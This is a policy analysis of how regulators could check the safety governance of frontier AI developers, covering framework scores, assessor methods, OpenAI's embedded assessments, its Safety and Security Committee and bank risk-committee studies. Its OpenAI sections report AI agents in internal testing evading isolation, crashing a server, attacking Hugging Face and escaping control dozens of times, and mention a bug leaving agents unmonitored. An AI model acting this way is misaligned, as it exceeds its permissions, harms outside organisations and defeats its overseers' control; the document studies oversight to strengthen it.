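Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* that employers' anti-discrimination structures became symbols of compliance, first inside companies and later in the courts. Krieger, Best and Edelman then studied a representative sample of federal court opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge treated the existence of a procedure as a sign that no discrimination had occurred, without examining whether the procedure worked. Some of those judges may have already favoured the employer and cited the procedure as an extra reason, so the study cannot show how often the procedures changed the outcome.

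Edelman's account doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. A personnel manager may sincerely believe that the law requires a grievance procedure, and a judge may agree because every respectable employer has one. Under a licence, if every frontier developer sets up a similar committee, staff at both the developers and the regulator could come to equate having one with being safe. The EU Code of Practice makes this easier by presuming that companies with its model structure comply.

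Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, is more suspicious of motives. Writing in 2003, after the Enron scandal, she pointed out that American law in many fields reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. But companies can easily imitate the signs of effectiveness, and courts and regulators struggle to tell whether a programme works, especially after the event.

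A company might want an ineffective programme if low penalties or a small chance of detection make breaking the rule profitable. Its managers might also want one if they gain from the misconduct while the company bears most of the loss. An executive at a frontier developer who holds shares and hopes to sell them soon after a launch is in a similar position. Krawiec thinks most managers want to obey the law, but even honest companies spend money on elaborate programmes to protect themselves when something goes wrong. Her point about imitation holds whether or not mandated structures reduce injuries or bank losses.

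Both accounts suggest that a regulator should give a licensee no credit for merely having a structure. A licence could state this: "The existence of a body, post or procedure that this licence requires is not evidence that it works, and shall not reduce any penalty."

### What the published frameworks show

The easiest check is to read what developers publish. Stelling and colleagues did this for twelve frameworks in a December 2025 study, using criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas, one of which was governance. They gave each framework one of seven marks on each criterion, from 0% if it did not mention the practice to 100% if its description was exemplary. A promise that the company "will" do something earned a higher mark than a statement that it "may consider" it. Two researchers gave the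 initial marks, and two others checked them for consistency.

Governance scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, with a median of 20%. A company that copied the best published practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%.

| Element of governance | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure for deciding whether a model goes ahead | 75%, shared by six companies | Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% |
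| Risk committee of senior managers | G42, 90% | At least nine scored 0% |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight scored 0% |
| Central team coordinating risk management | NVIDIA, 50% | All scored 25% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven scored 0%, including OpenAI and Meta |

Most companies had therefore written down how they decide, but few had written down who inside the company checks the decision.

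The scores measure what companies publish, and companies may break their promises. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The scores also do not measure quality. Naver earned its high mark for board oversight because its framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk management committee, and it would have earned the same mark if that committee had never refused anything.

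The study also has a possible conflict of interest. SaferAI, the organisation behind it, had helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, which earned the top marks for its risk committee and for external audit. SaferAI discloses this in the study and publishes the reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

The scores are also going out of date. Anthropic published a new version of its policy in February 2026, and the study does not cover OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Rankings depend on what the rater counts. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20% overall, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, partly because it looked beyond the frameworks. A regulator can use a low mark to work out what to ask a developer, but a high mark shows only that the developer's document is good.

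### What an assessor can check inside the company

Suppose the invented company now has all five arrangements, and the regulator sends an assessor for two weeks. She starts with the committee's minutes, looking for an objection from a named person, the answer it received and any change that followed. Unanimous approval at twelve meetings in a row would be a bad sign, although the members may have settled their disagreements by telephone beforehand. The company could also stage dissent by having a member raise a minor point that the chair quickly resolves. She should therefore compare the minutes with the objections evaluators wrote in the decision records and note which never reached the meeting.

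She then lists every decision that the committee changed or delayed. This is the most direct evidence of influence, but a company can manufacture a delay by proposing a launch date two weeks earlier than the one it wants. The dates promised to customers would reveal this. If sales staff had already quoted the "delayed" date, the committee did not change the company's plans.

The time between a warning and a director hearing about it matters as much. Suppose the company logged ten warnings in a year, and nine reached the committee within a day while the tenth took 40 days. The company will report the median, which is a day or less, but the assessor should ask about the tenth. The company could also understate the delay by not counting a message as a warning until a manager has classified it as one, so she should measure from the first message written by the person who noticed the problem.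 In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest checking, for systems that monitor AI agents, how many alerts filters discard before a reviewer sees them and whether reviewers acted on the rest quickly enough to prevent harm.

Vacancies and safety budgets are easy to count, but a company can disguise both without much difficulty. It can fill an empty post with an "acting" safety officer who keeps her old job in the product department. It can inflate the safety budget by including office security, or give evaluators their chips in the week after launch. The computing cluster's usage logs show when the evaluators' tests actually ran, so they are better evidence than the budget.

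Interviews can show whether employees would use the structure. The assessor could ask twenty of them to name the person who could have stopped the last release, and whether they would have taken a concern to that person. If they name six different people, the written procedure is not working. An anonymous survey reaches more staff but allows no follow-up questions, and a company can time it to get favourable answers, such as in the week after bonuses.

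The assessor should draw interviewees at random from the payroll, because choosing them is the company's best way to keep problems from coming up. If managers had ignored a safety concern from one employee in five, a random sample of twenty would include at least one such person about 99% of the time, while twenty people chosen by the company might include none. The assessor should also call people who left in the past year, if they are free to talk. Anthropic's framework was the only one in the Stelling study that promised not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

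Finally, the assessor can use a drill to test dissent. NVIDIA's framework commits it to regular safety drills, though mainly to test its emergency plans. The assessor could plant a flaw in an evaluation report, such as a time limit that is far too short, and see whether anybody notices and how far the objection gets. The drill has to be unannounced, or the company could prepare its staff. Even then it proves less than a real case, because refusing an imaginary release does not upset any customers. Planted flaws also reduce trust, so one or two a year is probably the limit.

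A company could cheat on any one of these checks, but it would be hard to cheat on all of them. A staged delay would have to be consistent with the promises to customers, the message logs, the cluster logs and the memories of employees the assessor picked at random.

### A committee that has delayed nothing

Suppose the committee has reviewed 20 releases and delayed none. How suspicious this should make the assessor depends on how often a working committee would delay a release. Assume that a working committee would delay 10% of releases and a rubber stamp 1%, perhaps by accident. The chance of no delays in 20 reviews is then about 12% (0.9^20) for the working committee and about 82% (0.99^20) for the rubber stamp.

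| Delays in 20 releases | Chance with a working committee | Chance with a rubber stamp | What the record favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% | 81.8% | Rubber stamp, by about 6.7 to 1 |
| 1 | 27.0% | 16.5% | Working committee, by about 1.6 to 1 |
| 2 | 28.5% | 1.6% | Working committee, by about 18 to 1 |

The assessor should combine these ratios with her prior belief about the committee. If she had thought it four times as likely to be working as not, a record with no delays would leave her about 63% confident that it was a rubber stamp, which would justify a closer look but not a penalty.

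Nobody has measured the 10% and 1% rates, and the result is sensitive to them. If the developer is careful enough that a good committee would delay only 3% of its releases, a clean record is just 1.5 times as likely with a rubber stamp as with a good committee. A developer with a major release every 110 days would also need about six years to reach twenty releases. The assessor could reach twenty decisions in about two years by including those on training runs and internal use, but several decisions about one model are not independent of each other.

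The inference can also fail because people change their behaviour when they expect a veto. Suppose one release in ten has a problem serious enough to justify a delay. The product team knows the committee will find such problems, so it fixes nine out of ten of them before submitting the papers. The committee then delays only 1% of releases, the same rate assumed for the rubber stamp. The record of 20 releases now gives no way to tell this committee from a rubber stamp, although the committee is doing its job better than the one that delays 10%.

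The assessor can tell the two apart by looking at what happened before the papers reached the committee. With these numbers, she would expect the team to have extended a test or postponed the launch on its own initiative in about two of 20 releases. She should then ask why. If a message from the head of product reads "the committee will never accept a one-hour limit", the committee has influenced a decision without holding a vote. If the team was worried only about bad publicity, the committee deserves no credit for the change.

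Delays can also make a weak committee look effective, because even a weak committee will send back some of a careless developer's poor proposals. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, its Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch until the company addresses safety concerns. The same caution applies to any delays it requests.

### Auditors under the FRONTIER Act

Few of these checks are possible from outside the company. The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act would give a yearly auditor access to the staff, records and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. With that access, the auditor could do most of the checks above, and would have reason to, because the bill would require an assessment of whether senior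 staff have real power.

The audit's weakness is that the developer chooses the auditor and writes the framework against which the auditor measures compliance. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The bill is stricter with the largest developers. Their licensed verification organisation would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. The organisation would also have to describe any material limit on its access. The revised bill may change these terms.

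### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

An auditor who visits once a year mostly sees what the company has prepared. An embedded assessor works inside the company, usually in its offices, with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. The main reason for wanting one, given in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

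Charnock and colleagues count METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring of its own AI agents and found, among other things, a bug that left some agents unmonitored. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was the second. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days on site at OpenAI instead of the planned two. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI systems to help.

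In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named the participating organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, a safety lab | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
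| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce, a nonprofit lab | OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

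In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

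Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

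The restrictions may matter little for studying a model's behaviour, but they would severely limit an assessment of governance. The company would control who was interviewed, and an assessor without the message logs could not tell when somebody first raised a warning. The pilots were not designed to assess governance. Even Charnock and colleagues, who want much broader access, give priority to monitoring, security controls and model alignment. The part of their plan closest to governance is checking whether alerts reach someone who acts on them, and they found no mention of that check in METR's account of its work at Anthropic.

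The Transluce agreement could still provide evidence about governance, because the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings even though OpenAI can request redactions before publication. If the findings are bad, a regulator could later ask when the directors read them and what they did next.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, but for a finding about governance it would let the company fill a vacancy or hold an overdue meeting before anybody outside heard about the problem.

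Developers are unlikely to offer outside evaluators much better terms voluntarily. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. A licence would have to guarantee access: "The regulator's assessor may interview any member of staff in private, read any message or draft about a covered decision, and attend any meeting of the board risk committee without notice. The licensee may ask the regulator to keep trade secrets and security details out of a published report, but may not withhold them from the assessor."

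Developers would object that an assessor with this much access could leak valuable secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting assessors, limiting what they can take off site, and imposing a cooling-off period before they work for a competitor. The assessor's independence also needs protection. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down, and he thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work. A licence could bar the developer from buying, investing in or recruiting from an assessor's organisation until two years after the assessment ends.

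Staff may also stop writing candid messages once they know an assessor can read them. The assessor should watch for a sudden absence of disagreement in a safety team's messages, which probably means the team now discusses its disagreements elsewhere.

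## How the conditions on OpenAI's 2025 restructuring have worked

OpenAI invited its embedded assessors and set their terms. It has less freedom with its Safety and Security Committee, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers a condition of letting the company restructure in October 2025. No other frontier developer is subject to anything as close to a governance condition. Nine months after the restructuring, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which severely tested the arrangement.

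### How two attorneys general came to set the terms

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later raised money through a for-profit business that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control and leave the nonprofit to run charitable programmes in fields such as health and education. Attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could challenge the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review in October 2024, and Rob Bonta of California ran a parallel one. Jennings's office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

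Under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The attorneys general agreed not to object to the new structure in return for about 20 commitments. California's are in a memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General's Office (2025) and OpenAI, and Delaware's very similar list is in a Statement of No Objection.

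These agreements do not require OpenAI to get permission to train or release a model. The attorneys general could withhold consent only to a single transaction, and they have given it. A licensing authority could refuse the next approval or rewrite a condition that had proved weak. California would need OpenAI's agreement to change the memorandum, and must take any dispute over it to a San Francisco court.

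Charity law also applied to OpenAI only because the company started as a charity, so it gives no state similar power over Google or Meta. But the agreements do fit OpenAI's structure closely, and the California text is public, unlike the security commitments Anthropic gave the Commerce Department in 2026.

### What the memorandum requires

The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation decide for themselves how to weigh interests other than shareholders', as The Fletcher School at Tufts University explains. Paragraph 8 of the California memorandum removes that choice on safety and security by requiring OpenAI's charter to make directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, benefits all of humanity.

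Paragraph 8 restricts a director's reasons, which are hard to police. A director may not vote for an early release because it would lift the share price, but she could cast the same vote because the model will help doctors or because a less careful rival would otherwise release one first. Both of those reasons fit the mission. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, regrets in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the rule does not explicitly cover decisions such as lobbying.

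The wording of the mission matters more under such a rule. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission in its latest tax filing. The change probably does not affect the directors' duty, because the memorandum refers to the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, and Delaware describes that mission as including safe development.

Paragraphs 9 and 11 of the memorandum cover the committee's powers. In September 2024 the nonprofit's board passed a resolution giving the committee oversight of safety practices in developing and deploying models. The memorandum keeps the committee inside the Foundation and requires a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can also order safeguards, and can halt a release even if the model is within every risk threshold.

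When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024).

Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. Paragraph 14 gave the Foundation a year to have at least one more director who does not sit on the company's board.

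Several of these terms would need changes before they could be used in a licence. OpenAI must give California the contract that creates the approval right, but it has published neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution, so outsiders can't tell which actions need approval. The Foundation must notify California before any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't say how far ahead, whereas it requires 21 days' notice of a change of control. Notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no power to refuse the change. The duty also covers only the committee's authority, so the Foundation could cut the committee's support staff without giving notice.

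The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but the memorandum expressly lets it halt only "the release of models or AI systems". Whether it could also stop a training run or an internal test probably depends on the unpublished documents.

### The committee's delays

The best evidence that the committee has influence is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, had held up models many other times by requesting more data before a final review, and had met no pushback.

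Two formal delays are evidence that the committee does not automatically approve what it receives. The informal delays suggest that managers had to satisfy the committee before it would vote. But the public does not know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the members. The delays may have come before October 2025, since the committee already had its main powers by then, and in that case the memorandum did not cause them.

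TechCrunch reported in September that the committee has the final say on releases, including that of Astra. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) carried the report in Ukrainian. Not For Private Gain found that, as of September 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still did not reflect the committee's power under the memorandum to stop a release.

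### Overlapping boards and no known staff

The Foundation controls the company mainly through its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so removing that board would have required them to remove themselves.

Other shareholders can remove directors too. The memorandum gives the Foundation "sole" power to appoint directors, but not to remove them, and shareholders can dismiss up to a third of the company's board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. If voting power matched the Foundation's initial 26% stake, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to agree, so this is unlikely. The Foundation's own finances may be a stronger influence. It will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain worries that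 this could bias the committee towards speed.

Paragraph 15 requires a majority of independent directors, but the company's board decides who counts as independent. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, which partners with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that appear in customer profiles on OpenAI's website. These ties don't show that any vote was wrongly decided. A licence that barred committee members from running companies that buy from the licensee would at least have kept Vélez and Vince off the committee.

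The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, though it had hired people to make grants. At the Musk trial Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety. He was right about who does the research, but the agreements also make the Foundation responsible for checking the company's work.

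The lack of staff is odd because paragraph 13 requires the company to supply, free of charge, the employees, models and other resources that the Foundation reasonably requires. If the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The directors have probably not asked for evaluators, though OpenAI may have assigned some without announcing it. Evaluators borrowed from the company would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be checking their own managers.

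### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble for about two months before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain compiled this timeline from press reports and OpenAI's disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchange messages on an improvised board; a team notices in May but does not grasp the significance |
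| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server; OpenAI patches it |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that somebody has attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Paragraph 8 did not directly apply to most of these decisions. It controls what directors may consider, and the responders who let the evaluation continue on 27 June were not directors. A power to halt releases would not have helped either, because the agents were running in internal tests.

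Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. The memorandum does not require anyone to tell the committee. Kolter receives the information that goes to the company's board, so if managers don't pass a warning to the board, it may not reach him. The board committee clause suggested earlier would have required the safety officer to notify the committee within 24 hours of a failed safeguard. The committee would then have known about the server crash before the evaluations resumed on 7 July, and could at least have asked why they needed to resume.

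After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by early September, according to the TechCrunch report.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, formerly a trustee of Anthropic's Trust, would join its board and the committee. His appointment satisfied paragraph 14 seven weeks before the deadline because he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He remains a government adviser and, in that role, will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

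The committee now has two members with technical expertise in AI safety. OpenAI recruited Kolter in 2024 partly for his work on testing model robustness, and Christiano's government work was even closer to the testing that the committee reviews. Both would probably qualify as expert members under the sample definition given earlier.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but warned that the figures only expressed his beliefs. He wrote that his decision to join the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

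*OpenAI Report Card* considers Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suspects that it was timed for public relations. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. Public relations may explain the timing, but the deadline probably mattered as well. OpenAI had named nobody for ten months, and it put the two directors it recruited in July on both boards. Without paragraph 14, it could have done the same with Christiano.

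### California's suit

The memorandum gave Bonta's office the right to quarterly meetings with senior people at the company and to "timely information about its operations". Neither side has published anything about the meetings. After the Hugging Face hack, Bonta used other powers. He had opened an investigation by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), and his office issued subpoenas. Officials in 15 states sought answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Iowa had no agreement with OpenAI, and it is not clear that California's agreement got California answers any sooner.

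On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the company. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

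Bonta's lawyers say in the complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. They allege that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents, and that it answered the subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. California has yet to prove these allegations. If the figure is right, OpenAI's overseers ought to have known about the incidents, and a committee with proper reporting would have had dozens of occasions to ask what was going wrong.

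California's lawyers also quote a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which they attribute to current and former OpenAI employees. Christiano, a member of the safety committee, used the same sentence in his statement on joining the board of the Foundation, which California is suing.

Bonta wants an injunction, civil penalties and abatement (an order to end a public nuisance). The statutes on the complaint's first page concern unfair business practices and nuisance, whereas the memorandum rests on charity law and contains no penalties. He may also have doubted that he could show a breach of the memorandum. Most of its safety terms concern what directors consider and what the committee may do, while the complaint is largely about how OpenAI tested and monitored its agents. A director could have fully complied with paragraph 8 all summer without preventing anything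 California complains of.

OpenAI attributes the attack to having underestimated the model, whereas California alleges that the company knew the model was dangerous. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" and promised new safeguards. It also wrote to California's governor in support of stronger state rules, including independent audits and shutdown controls, as *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges. OpenAI named its first embedded assessors on the day Bonta sued.

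### What outsiders can confirm

In September 2026, before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments.

| Grade | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The committee's power to halt releases; headquarters in California |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The contract giving the committee its approval right; meetings with the attorneys general |
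| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Independent audit, pay and nominating committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; staff and resources for the Foundation; majority of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | Another Foundation-only director; the annual report |

The critics could confirm only a quarter of the commitments. They presumed OpenAI was meeting the largest group of them, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. A hostile reviewer gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt on the approval right, which is the core of the arrangement.

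Paragraph 17 requires the company to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress towards the mission. Such a report should have supplied some of the missing information about the committee's work. The first anniversary passed on 28 October, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a report by early December. The paragraph sets no due date, however, and OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the year.

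Even when the report appears, it may not mention the committee, because the memorandum does not list what the report must contain. A long account of medical research and grants might meet the requirement. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to state which actions need the committee's approval, when the committee has used its powers, what staff it has and how it learned of the incidents before the attack. A licence could require those four answers by a fixed date each year.

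### What one company's first year can show

Defenders of the agreements have a reasonable case. Jennings described them as giving "primacy for safety and security", and the California Attorney General's Office also presented them as a way to ensure that OpenAI prioritises safety (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). OpenAI argues that the Foundation's control keeps the mission at the centre of the business. The original proposal would have left the nonprofit without that control. The committee has delayed models since it was set up. Christiano, one of the field's most outspoken researchers, now sits on it and wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously its other members took the risks.

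Critics disagree about how much the agreements are worth. *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, and argues that a board with such conflicts of interest was never likely to put the mission before profit. Not For Private Gain considers the safeguards weaker than those OpenAI had before 2025, but important enough that the attorneys general should insist on them.

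The critics are right about the overlap, but they have not shown that it caused the summer's failure. Staff made the known decisions between May and July. A board with no ties to the company would also have missed the warnings if nobody had passed them on.

One case cannot show whether the agreements made OpenAI safer, because nobody can observe the company without them. Comparing it with rivals helps little. Not For Private Gain reports that models from Anthropic and Meta, which have no such agreements, also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during 2026, though it considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. OpenAI was also preparing for a stock market listing and fighting Musk in court, and either could have made its directors more careful. But a single failure shows that a qualified chair with the power to halt releases does not protect the public from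 a model still in testing.

The most useful missing fact is when the committee first learned that agents had escaped. If its members knew in June and let the tests continue, the problem lies with the directors, and more independent ones might have acted differently. If they learned only after Hugging Face's disclosure, the main fault was that nobody had a duty to tell them, which a drafter could fix with one clause. The Foundation could publish the date now. Otherwise it may emerge only through California's suit, as Kolter's account of the delays emerged through Musk's.

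## What studies of banks and workplaces show about mandated structures

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general bind only one company, but governments have required risk committees, named managers and safety plans in banks and factories for decades. Researchers can therefore compare banks and factories that had to adopt a structure with similar ones that did not. They mostly measure bad loans, injuries and pollution, which are common enough to analyse.

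Firms that choose a strong structure differ from firms that adopt it only because they must. Suppose ten careful banks set up risk committees and lose 2% of their loans in a bad year, while ten careless banks without committees lose 4%. A researcher who compares the two groups might conclude that committees halve losses. A new law then makes the careless banks set up committees, and in the next bad year they lose 4% again. In this example, the committees made no difference. The careful banks lost less because they were careful, which was also why they chose to have committees.

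A licence would bind developers whether or not they wanted its conditions, so the most useful studies are of firms that were required to adopt their governance structures.

### Stronger risk functions at American banks

The most encouraging result comes from banks that chose their own structures. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each bank's risk function every year from six facts in its filings. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience and whether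 the committee met more often than average.

The main measure of risk was a bank's average share price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. The average across banks was 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis, roughly the gap between a typical bank and a fairly strong one, had falls about 11% smaller in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans.

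Ellul and Yerramilli then compared each bank with itself in other years between 1995 and 2010. An improvement of the same size in the score was followed by falls about 13% smaller the next year, which would reduce the average from 4.7% to 4.1%. This comparison removes permanent differences between banks, such as a long tradition of caution, but not changes in a bank's attitude to risk. A new chief executive who wants less risk might sell dangerous assets and promote the risk officer in the same year, and the effect of the sale would then appear to come from the promotion.

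To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, which a change of mind at that bank could not have caused. The result held, but they still call the two explanations very difficult to separate, and claim only that changes in risk appetite cannot explain the whole effect. Their data also give some reason for doubt, because the banks hit hardest by the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk functions in later years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change.

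The study is also of little help to a drafter choosing between clauses, because neither the officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board's oversight could reproduce the long-run result on its own.

### Banks that had to set up a committee

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banking groups with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a board risk committee. Groups with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. They had until 2015 to comply. Congress later raised the $10 billion threshold.

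*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compares the change in risk at 14 large banks that had no committee when the law passed with the change at 38 that already had one. The end of the crisis and the new stress tests affected both groups, so the comparison should roughly cancel out their effects. Risk fell in both groups, but slightly more at the banks that already had a committee. After the researchers controlled for other differences between the banks, the law's effect on those that had lacked a committee was close to zero.

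They then compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which should be similar except that the law applied only to the larger ones. They again found no effect.

The researchers also looked separately at committees that met the most easily checked legal requirements: being a separate committee, having an independent chair and meeting at least quarterly. These committees did no better on the main measures of risk. This is a problem for anyone drafting a licence, because an inspector can verify those features in an afternoon and would be tempted to stop there.

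Banks that the law forced to appoint a chief risk officer appeared to become riskier. Their share-price volatility rose, relative to other large banks, by about 23% of the typical level, but there were only four such banks, too few to support any conclusion. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also describe work by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, who found that banks that hired a chief risk officer between 1995 and 2010 took on more risk through derivatives. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances.

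Fourteen banks is also a small sample, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The data end in 2015, when the last banks to comply had hardly begun using their committees. The researchers also excluded banks that failed or were acquired, and so left out the cases that a risk committee is meant to prevent.

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, followed banks until 2018 and likewise found no fall in risk at those that the law had forced to set up committees. The share prices of banks that had set up committees voluntarily fell less on their worst days but were more volatile overall. The clearest benefit appeared where these banks had appointed members with experience or training in risk and finance. Raising the share of such members from none to half the committee was associated with a drop in bad loans of 0.25% of assets, compared with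 a 2006 average of about 0.5%. Banks that added experts after the law passed showed no such benefit, and their loan losses were higher.

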